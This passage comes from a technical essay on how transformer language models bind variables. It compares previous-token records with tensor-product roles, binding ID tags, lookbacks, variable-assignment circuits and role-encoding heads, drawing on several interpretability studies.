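The update recovers the old filler, $Tu$, by unbinding, then subtracts the old binding and adds the new one. Unbinding $r$ from the result gives $Tu + (f - Tu)(r \cdot u) = f$, because $r \cdot u = 1$. The other roles keep their fillers because their dual vectors are orthogonal to $r$.

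The earlier two-dimensional example had the = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), current = (1, 0) and previous = (0, 1). Changing the previous token from "the" to "cat" gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both columns now contain "cat". Without the subtraction, the second column would have been (1, 1), which is "the" plus "cat".

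Instead, the network that Smolensky and colleagues compiled adds the new value at double strength, and then a clean-up step keeps only the largest entry in each register. If a register holds (1, 0), adding twice (0, 1) gives (1, 2), which the clean-up step turns into (0, 1). Ordinary transformers have no such step, since their normalisation rescales the whole vector and leaves the old value in place.

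A previous-token head can't perform the subtraction because it reads from the previous position, and the old value is at the current one. Two heads in the same layer could do it. One would attend to the source of the new value and write it. The other would attend to its own position, read the previous-token subspace and write its contents back with the opposite sign. Since both read the residual stream as it was before the layer, the second head wouldn't erase the new value. It would need to put nearly all its attention on its own position, because at 90%, at least a tenth of the old value would normally remain. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel earlier information, but this doesn't establish that models replace stored tokens in this way.

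Dhayalkar describes each step of a model's written reasoning as adding or modifying role-filler pairs, and represents the step as an addition to the model's state. To modify a pair by addition, the model has to add the difference between the new filler and the old one, so it must first retrieve the old filler.

### Is a new record a rebinding?

When a transformer processes "the cat sat", a previous-token head writes "the" at the position of "cat" and "cat" at the position of "sat". The second value doesn't overwrite the first, so it is more accurate to say that each position has its own variable, which receives a value once, than that a single variable changes at every step. By this description, the head makes new bindings and never rebinds anything. Rebinding is also unnecessary, because the word before "sat" doesn't change when the text gets longer.

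Rebinding does matter for the variable "what came after 'the'", whose value is first "cat" and then "mat". A program that stored only the latest value would return "mat". The induction circuit keeps both values and returns a blend if their scores are equal. It can imitate reassignment if the induction head prefers recent matches. For example, if each token of distance lowers the score by 0.5, "mat" scores 2 higher than "cat" because it is four positions closer, so it gets 88% of the attention. This changes which value is mostly retrieved but leaves the stored records unchanged.

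Because a transformer keeps old values, it can still use them when the context calls for it, whereas a program that has overwritten "cat" can't recover it. In the San Antonio example, the older value was the right answer, and a fixed preference for recent matches would have chosen "Francisco". But a model that keeps both values has to learn when the new one replaces the old one and when both remain valid.

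### Can a bound pair become a filler?

Representing some sentences requires fillers that are themselves structures. In "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse", an example from van der Velde and de Kamps, the agent of "chases" is the whole phrase "the cat that the dog bites". Within that phrase, "cat" also fills the role of the one bitten.

Vector symbolic architectures, such as the one used to build a version of the programming language Lisp in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), support nested structure directly. A bound pair is the same size as any other vector, so it can itself be bound again. But unbinding is only approximate, so errors can build up from level to level.

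A second previous-token head in a later layer can also copy a bound pair. Leave out position vectors, and call the OV maps of the two heads $M_1$ and $M_2$. After the first head, the residual stream at "cat" is $e(\text{cat}) + M_1 e(\text{the})$. At "sat", the second head attends to "cat" and copies this whole sum, so the residual stream there becomes

$$e(\text{sat}) + M_1 e(\text{cat}) + M_2 e(\text{cat}) + M_2 M_1 e(\text{the})$$

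The last two terms are $M_2$ applied to "cat preceded by 'the'". This pair is now the filler of the role "before this one", and "the" has passed through two maps, which mark it as the token two back. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* has a term of the same kind in its sum for two successive heads. The nesting requires $M_2$ to read the previous-token subspace as well as the ordinary embedding directions. If $M_2$ reads only the embedding directions, it copies "cat" without "the".

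The number of layers limits how often a model can repeat this, because each step must happen in a later layer than the one before. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so a chain could reach at most eleven tokens back if the last layer is kept for the induction head.

Dimensions set a tighter limit. The second head has to send both tokens through the same 64 dimensions. Suppose that the tokens share this space equally and that the head compares each one with 1,024 others. By the rough formula used earlier for random directions, the largest accidental overlap grows as follows, where a true match gives 1:

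| Tokens carried by one head | Dimensions per token | Largest accidental overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.93 |

The formula overestimates these overlaps, and several heads can share the tokens between them. But a single head can't carry many tokens and keep them all recognisable.

A tensor product can keep every level exact, but it pays in size. To represent "the cat" as the left branch of a tree and "sat" as the right branch, one can write

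$$(\text{the} \otimes \text{left} + \text{cat} \otimes \text{right}) \otimes \text{left} \;+\; \text{sat} \otimes \text{right}$$

If fillers have 64 entries and roles have two, "sat" takes up 128 entries while "the" and "cat" take up 256, so each depth needs its own block. Block size doubles with each level and reaches 1,024 entries at the fourth, more than GPT-2 small's residual stream has. Gayler considers tensor products impractical because of this exponential growth.

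Recursive roles have two advantages over a chain of previous-token heads. First, the same vector "left" is used at every depth, so a process that can unbind it once can unbind it again from the result. In the chain, a later component has to undo $M_2$ and then $M_1$, which takes separate weights for each depth. Second, the tree can take whatever shape the sentence requires, while the chain always nests by adjacency. At "chases" the chain stores "bites", inside that "dog", and so on, reaching "cat" only at the fifth step. This structure doesn't show that "cat" is the agent of "chases" or that the words between them form a clause about the cat.

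### What a whole transformer can do

Many of these limits apply to the previous-token head and not to transformers in general. Other heads can attend directly to distant words, so information about "cat" can reach "chases" without five separate copies. MLPs can combine what different heads write. But a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token.

Smolensky and colleagues remove this limit by letting their network run a group of layers repeatedly until nothing changes. One such group labels each symbol with the part of the prompt it belongs to. At first, only the part's opening symbol has the label. In each pass, every position copies the label from the position before it, and adopts that label if it has none of its own. The label moves one position to the right per pass until it reaches the end of the part, however long the part is. This looped previous-token step depends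 on overwriting, because each pass has to replace the copied label. Smolensky and colleagues prove that, with loops and overwriting, their kind of network can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, using five layers for each instruction in the machine's table.

A standard transformer has no such loop within one pass, but it goes through all its layers again for every token it generates. Smolensky and colleagues describe preliminary work on a task that makes use of this. A prompt defines "swap" as exchanging two items and "twice" as repeating one, and then asks for

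```
swap ( twice ( a b ) , swap ( c , d ) )
```

The network first writes the results of the inner functions, "a b a b" and "d c". It then writes the simpler expression `swap ( a b a b , d c )`, and from that the answer, "d c a b a b". No single vector has to contain the whole nested structure, because the text holds the intermediate results. Each result is a changed value written in a new place, so the network doesn't need to erase the expression it replaces. In a standard transformer that worked this way, a previous-token head could record the tokens of "a b a b" as it would any other text, and later steps could search those records, which would contain no nesting.

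## Do models bind names, objects and variables in the same way?

Language models can bind in several ways, and only some need a previous-token head. In a small transformer that does arithmetic with variables, a previous-token head stores each variable's name beside its number. A large model that reads where two people live can instead give each person and the matching country a shared tag, without storing one beside the other. In both cases, the model adds information to a residual stream and a later head finds it by matching.

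### Tags for "Alice" and "France"

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, were the first to describe such tags, which they call binding ID vectors. Their main task gives the model a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and recall Thailand's capital.

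They proposed that the model adds one vector to the name and one to the country in each pair. For pair number $k$, the two positions then contain

$$f_E(\text{name}) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(\text{country}) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the words, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as a later component can match them to each other. When the question mentions Bob, that component searches for the country whose tag is paired with Bob's.

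With a previous-token record, the vector at "sat" contains its partner, "cat". The tagged vector at "France" doesn't contain its partner, so it would be the same if the first person were Carol instead of Alice.

Moving a vector between texts can tell the two methods apart. Suppose we replace the vector at "ran" in "the dog ran off . the dog" with the vector at "sat" from another text. If the moved vector contains a record of "cat", an induction head looking for "dog" no longer finds a match there, so it should not predict "sat". If "dog" and the moved vector instead carry matching tags for the first pair, the model should predict "sat".

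Feng and Steinhardt did the equivalent with LLaMA 30B. They replaced the vectors at one country with those from a text about other people, and kept all other vectors fixed. When they asked the model about the original person, it answered according to the new country, as the tag account predicts.

They also edited the tags directly. Subtracting the average vector for the first country from the average vector for the second cancels out the countries themselves and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The table gives the model's accuracy, counting the original pairs as correct:

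| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the most convincing evidence, because two edits that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to cancel each other out.

The tags also don't depend on one sentence structure. In a version with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own tags gave 88%. Tags from sentences about favourite foods gave 80%, and those from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%. Tags from a format that lists all the names before all the countries worked almost as well as the task's own, at 87%.

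It is less clear what the tags represent. Each person in these texts has one country, and the pairs follow one another, so a tag could mean "first" or "second". In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small subspace that mainly encodes this order and affects which items the model binds. On this account, the tag is a position in a list, which is less abstract than an arbitrary label but still contains nothing about the other item in the pair.

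Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in multiple-choice questions. A prompt gave the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They replaced only the vectors at the end of the word "Negative" and at the space after it, using vectors from a prompt with the two letters swapped. This almost completely reversed which letter the model gave for which option. "Negative" came first in both prompts, so an order tag would not have changed. The vectors must have contained the letter itself, much as the vector at "sat" contains "cat".

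These experiments show how the model stores a binding, not how it creates one. Previous-token heads could still help to write the tags.

### Finding a partner in a long list

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can use an order tag later, through a mechanism the paper calls a lookback. The model creates a reference, such as "first character", at an early token. One copy of the reference goes to the position that holds the information, and another goes to the later token where the model will use it. An attention head matches the two copies and retrieves the information.

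The induction circuit has nearly the same form. The record of "cat" at "sat" is the stored copy, and "sat" is the information to fetch. But the second "cat" is a new occurrence of the word in the text, not a copy made by the model. The reference is also a particular word, whereas Prakash and colleagues' references encode the characters' order, regardless of who the characters are.

Both this study and Feng and Steinhardt's concentrated on texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an answer. Take two texts with the following pairs:

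| Place in list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The first text ends with a question about what Tim loves, and the second with a question about what Ann loves. The experimenters copied the residual stream at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the model would retrieve the answer. If the copied vector means "second in the list", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If it points to the answer "pie", the model should find "pie" in its new place in the first text and give that answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

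The positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model often chose an item a few places away, which suggests that its information about position was only approximate. For Gemma 2 2B, a formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely.

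The lexical mechanism is the closest to an induction circuit, since it uses "Ann" to find "ale". However, the token before "ale" is "loves", so a single previous-token head would store "loves" instead of "Ann". Either a chain of such heads or a head that attends directly to "Ann" has to copy the name to the position of "ale".

Information can't move backward in these models, so "tea" can't leave a record at "Tim". A question such as "Who loves tea?" therefore needs another method. The effect appears when one mechanism at a time is left out of the formula:

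| Mechanisms in the formula | Similarity when the answer comes first in its group | Similarity when it comes last |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the model answers "Who loves tea?" by picking up a pointer at "tea" and using it to fetch "Tim" from Tim's own position. In principle, it could instead read a "Tim" stored at "tea", which would use the stored word as the value of a variable. When they transferred the pointer to a text that didn't contain the answer, the model failed to produce it, but it produced the missing word when they transferred the residual stream one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The pointer may still encode the word, but in a form that heads can only use for matching.

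### When a name comes just before its number

A previous-token record is enough for binding if the text always puts the two items next to each other. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as

```
f 17 a 42 + f 19 =
```

The sequence assigns 17 to `f` and 42 to `a`, then asks for `f` plus 19. The answer is 36. (Sums wrap around at 59, as hours do at 12.) The trained model finds it as follows:

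1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it. The position of 17 receives a transformed copy of `f`.
2. In the same layer, the equals sign attends to `f` and 19 in the sum and copies both through the same OV map.
3. In the second layer, the equals sign matches its copy of `f` with the one at 17 and fetches 17. It also fetches 19 from the sum.
4. The MLP in that layer adds the two numbers.

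Unlike in an ordinary induction circuit, both sides of the comparison are copies that the same head made. The score for a variable $v$ in the sum and a variable $u$ stored at a number is roughly

$$\big(M e(v)\big)^\top B\, M e(u)$$

In the trained weights, this is high when $u$ and $v$ are the same variable and low otherwise. The arrangement resembles a lookback in which the variable's name is the reference.

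The model also computes with the number it retrieves instead of only repeating it. Exoo and colleagues isolated the last part of the circuit by giving the MLP only what the second head would copy from two numbers, and the MLP added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The full model correctly answered 99.6% of sums with a variable in a position where it had never appeared in training. For example, it could answer `b + 14` after seeing `b` only in sums such as `14 + b`.

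This generality took time to develop. The model first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to look up variables at around step 5,300. Until about step 14,500, it still failed when one variable appeared in a position where it had never appeared during training. So for thousands of steps, the model's lookup circuit worked but didn't treat all variables alike.

The first-layer head is also narrower than a general previous-token head. Numbers attend to variables more than to other tokens, and the head tends to favour later positions. The format never puts a variable exactly two places before a number, so the head doesn't have to rule out that position. It reliably finds the right variable in these sequences, but in a phrase like "the cat" it wouldn't necessarily record "the" at the position of "cat".

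### Following a chain of assignments

In the programs that Wu and colleagues used, each name is two tokens before its value, with an equals sign between them. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query, as in this shortened example:

```
b=8
q=b
z=q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, three steps away from `z`. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 such programs, which required up to four steps and contained other chains as distractions.

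For the first 800 steps of training, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked surprisingly well because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. In the last phase, the model learned to follow the assignments and reached over 99.9% accuracy. It still kept the first-line shortcut, and followed the assignments when the shortcut would have failed.

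To trace the general method, the experimenters ran the program again with a different number in place of 8. They copied vectors from this second run into the first and checked where this changed the answer. The number moved from `8` to the `b` in `q=b`, then to the `q` in `z=q`, and finally to the query. Most of these moves happened in layers 6 to 9, and one head took part in two of them. The tracing is less complete for four-step chains, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment even though the model still answered correctly.

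Wu and colleagues also found separate subspaces for names and values. At the right-hand side of an assignment, 10 directions carried the number and 26 carried the name from the left-hand side. Swapping only the number directions with those from another program changed the answer as expected in 92.17% of cases, compared with 87.08% for the name directions. These swaps are much narrower interventions than disabling a head, and they come close to the test that would settle what a previous-token record does.

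The results suggest that the model stores the name `b` beside 8, much as a previous-token head stores "cat" beside "sat". At `q=b`, the model can then look up the stored `b`, retrieve 8, and store it beside the name `q` for the next lookup. A head that attends two tokens back could store these names, because every line has the same format. Wu and colleagues didn't establish which head stores them.

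They describe the residual stream as addressable memory. The address is a name stored with the value, so the model still searches by content, as an induction head does. But it copies the value to a new position, where a later head can look it up under another name. This is stronger evidence for variables than the induction circuit, which only needs to retrieve a token once to predict it.

### "Anna lives in"

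Large models trained on ordinary text offer a harder test. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Mark lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The three models each use about a billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has seven billion in total and activates only some of them. Xu disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts. The effects on accuracy, in percentage points, were:

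| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all heads | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Previous-token heads disabled | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Induction heads disabled | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| Five heads selected for this task disabled | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Random heads disabled | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

Previous-token heads had the largest effect in OLMo and OLMoE. In Pythia, disabling them did no more damage than disabling random heads, but Pythia is a poor test because it performed badly on the task even before any heads were disabled. Disabling five heads that attended to both cities almost equally raised its accuracy to 86.4%, so Pythia evidently had the right information, and those heads interfered with its use. A useful next experiment would be to disable the previous-token heads with these five also disabled.

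The results for OLMo and OLMoE are good evidence that previous-token heads help with this task, but it isn't clear that they bind Anna to Paris. The final words repeat the first sentence exactly, so a model can find "Paris" by continuing a repeated phrase. The token before each city doesn't distinguish them, because "in" precedes both, just as "the" precedes both "cat" and "mat". The model needs the name, which is three tokens before each city. A chain of previous-token heads could carry information about the name forward one token at a time, or the model could use order tags or a head that attends directly to the name.

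Rewording the question would help separate these possibilities. So would adding words between the name and the city, as in "Anna, a retired teacher from Leeds, lives in Paris". A long enough insertion would put the name out of reach of a chain of previous-token heads, but it shouldn't affect a tag much.

Results from another task in the same study make it less likely that these heads play a general role in binding names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Disabling the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy on such sentences by 82 points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. The three models evidently use these heads differently, even for simple tasks with two names.

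### Roles that have their own vectors

A previous-token head records a filler, and the filler's role is built into the head's weights. Other heads do roughly the reverse. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B patterns like the ones Marcus played to infants, but made of random tokens. A prompt using words from the running example could be "cat sat cat", "on mat on", "the dog", and the answer would be "the". The model got 95% of the random-token problems right after two examples.

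According to Yang and colleagues, the model completes these patterns in three stages. Early heads detect that the third word of an example matches the first and record that it has role A in the pattern, but not which word it is. Heads in middle layers use these records to predict that an A comes next. Later heads then search the unfinished example for the word with role A.

To test this, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. In "cat sat cat" the last word repeats the first, and in "sat cat cat" it repeats the second. Copying the outputs of certain heads from one prompt to the other shifted the prediction towards the answer that fits the source prompt's pattern. The early heads' outputs were also more alike for the same role than for the same word. The heads that predict the next role are different from standard induction heads, so the model isn't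 applying the ordinary induction circuit to unusual input.

The last stage looks up the word that has the role A, something an induction head never does. Here the role is a vector that other heads can compute and pass on. However, Yang and colleagues' patterns are very short, and the roles depend only on which words are the same.

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) found explicit roles in a much smaller transformer that translates symbols into colours. Suppose the prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives "B S D" as "pink blue pink". S therefore means "third, first, third", and "A S B" should become "blue red blue". The model links each colour in the example to the position of its symbol, assigns the new symbols to those positions, and outputs their colours in the order set by the example.

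Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for two symbols without changing the symbols. The head that selects colours then attended to the other colour, and accuracy fell from 94% to only 76% because other heads do overlapping work. Tang and colleagues compare this separation of positions from symbols to role-filler binding. It is closer to the classical idea than a previous-token record is, since the model can assign a new filler to an existing role. But the roles are tied to a fixed layout, and performance fell to chance when the prompt used "S A B" instead of "A S B".

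The objects in a picture have no natural reading order, so they have no useful previous token. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. At the word "star", a group of heads matches the request with the image and writes a pointer to the correct panel. Later heads follow the pointer and read the letter. Copying in the outputs of 16 heads from the first group, taken from a run with a different image and question, made the model read the panel at that run's location in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads did so in at most 0.1%. The heads in the first group also handled questions about colour, so they aren't specific to shapes.

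### What the previous-token record has in common with the others

Most of these mechanisms fit one scheme. A position holds some content $c$, such as "sat", and a label $a$ that the model has added through a map $R$. A later head compares a search vector $q$ with the label and copies the content:

$$\text{score} = q^\top B R\, a, \qquad \text{output} = C c$$

In the induction circuit, the label is the preceding word and $R$ is the OV map of the previous-token head. In *Assign and Add*, the label is a variable name. An order tag such as "second" or a role such as A can serve as a label in the same way.

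The kind of label determines which mistakes are likely. Words make precise labels, but they fail when the same word labels two things, as "the" does for "cat" and "mat". Order tags can distinguish those two, but the tags become harder to tell apart in the middle of a long list. They also wouldn't solve the running example, because the final "the" doesn't indicate whether the first or second noun should follow.

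The previous-token record is the only mechanism here that is limited to adjacent words. None of the experiments shows a model assigning a role such as "agent" across sentences with different grammar. Models may well be able to do that, but these tasks mostly let them rely on order, fixed formats or repeated words.

The previous-token record therefore looks like one binding mechanism among several rather than the basis of the others, though it could help build some of them. To test this, one could disable previous-token heads in one of the larger Pythia models, where Feng and Steinhardt found tags, and then swap the tags. If swapping them still reversed the answers, the model would have to be forming its tags without those heads.
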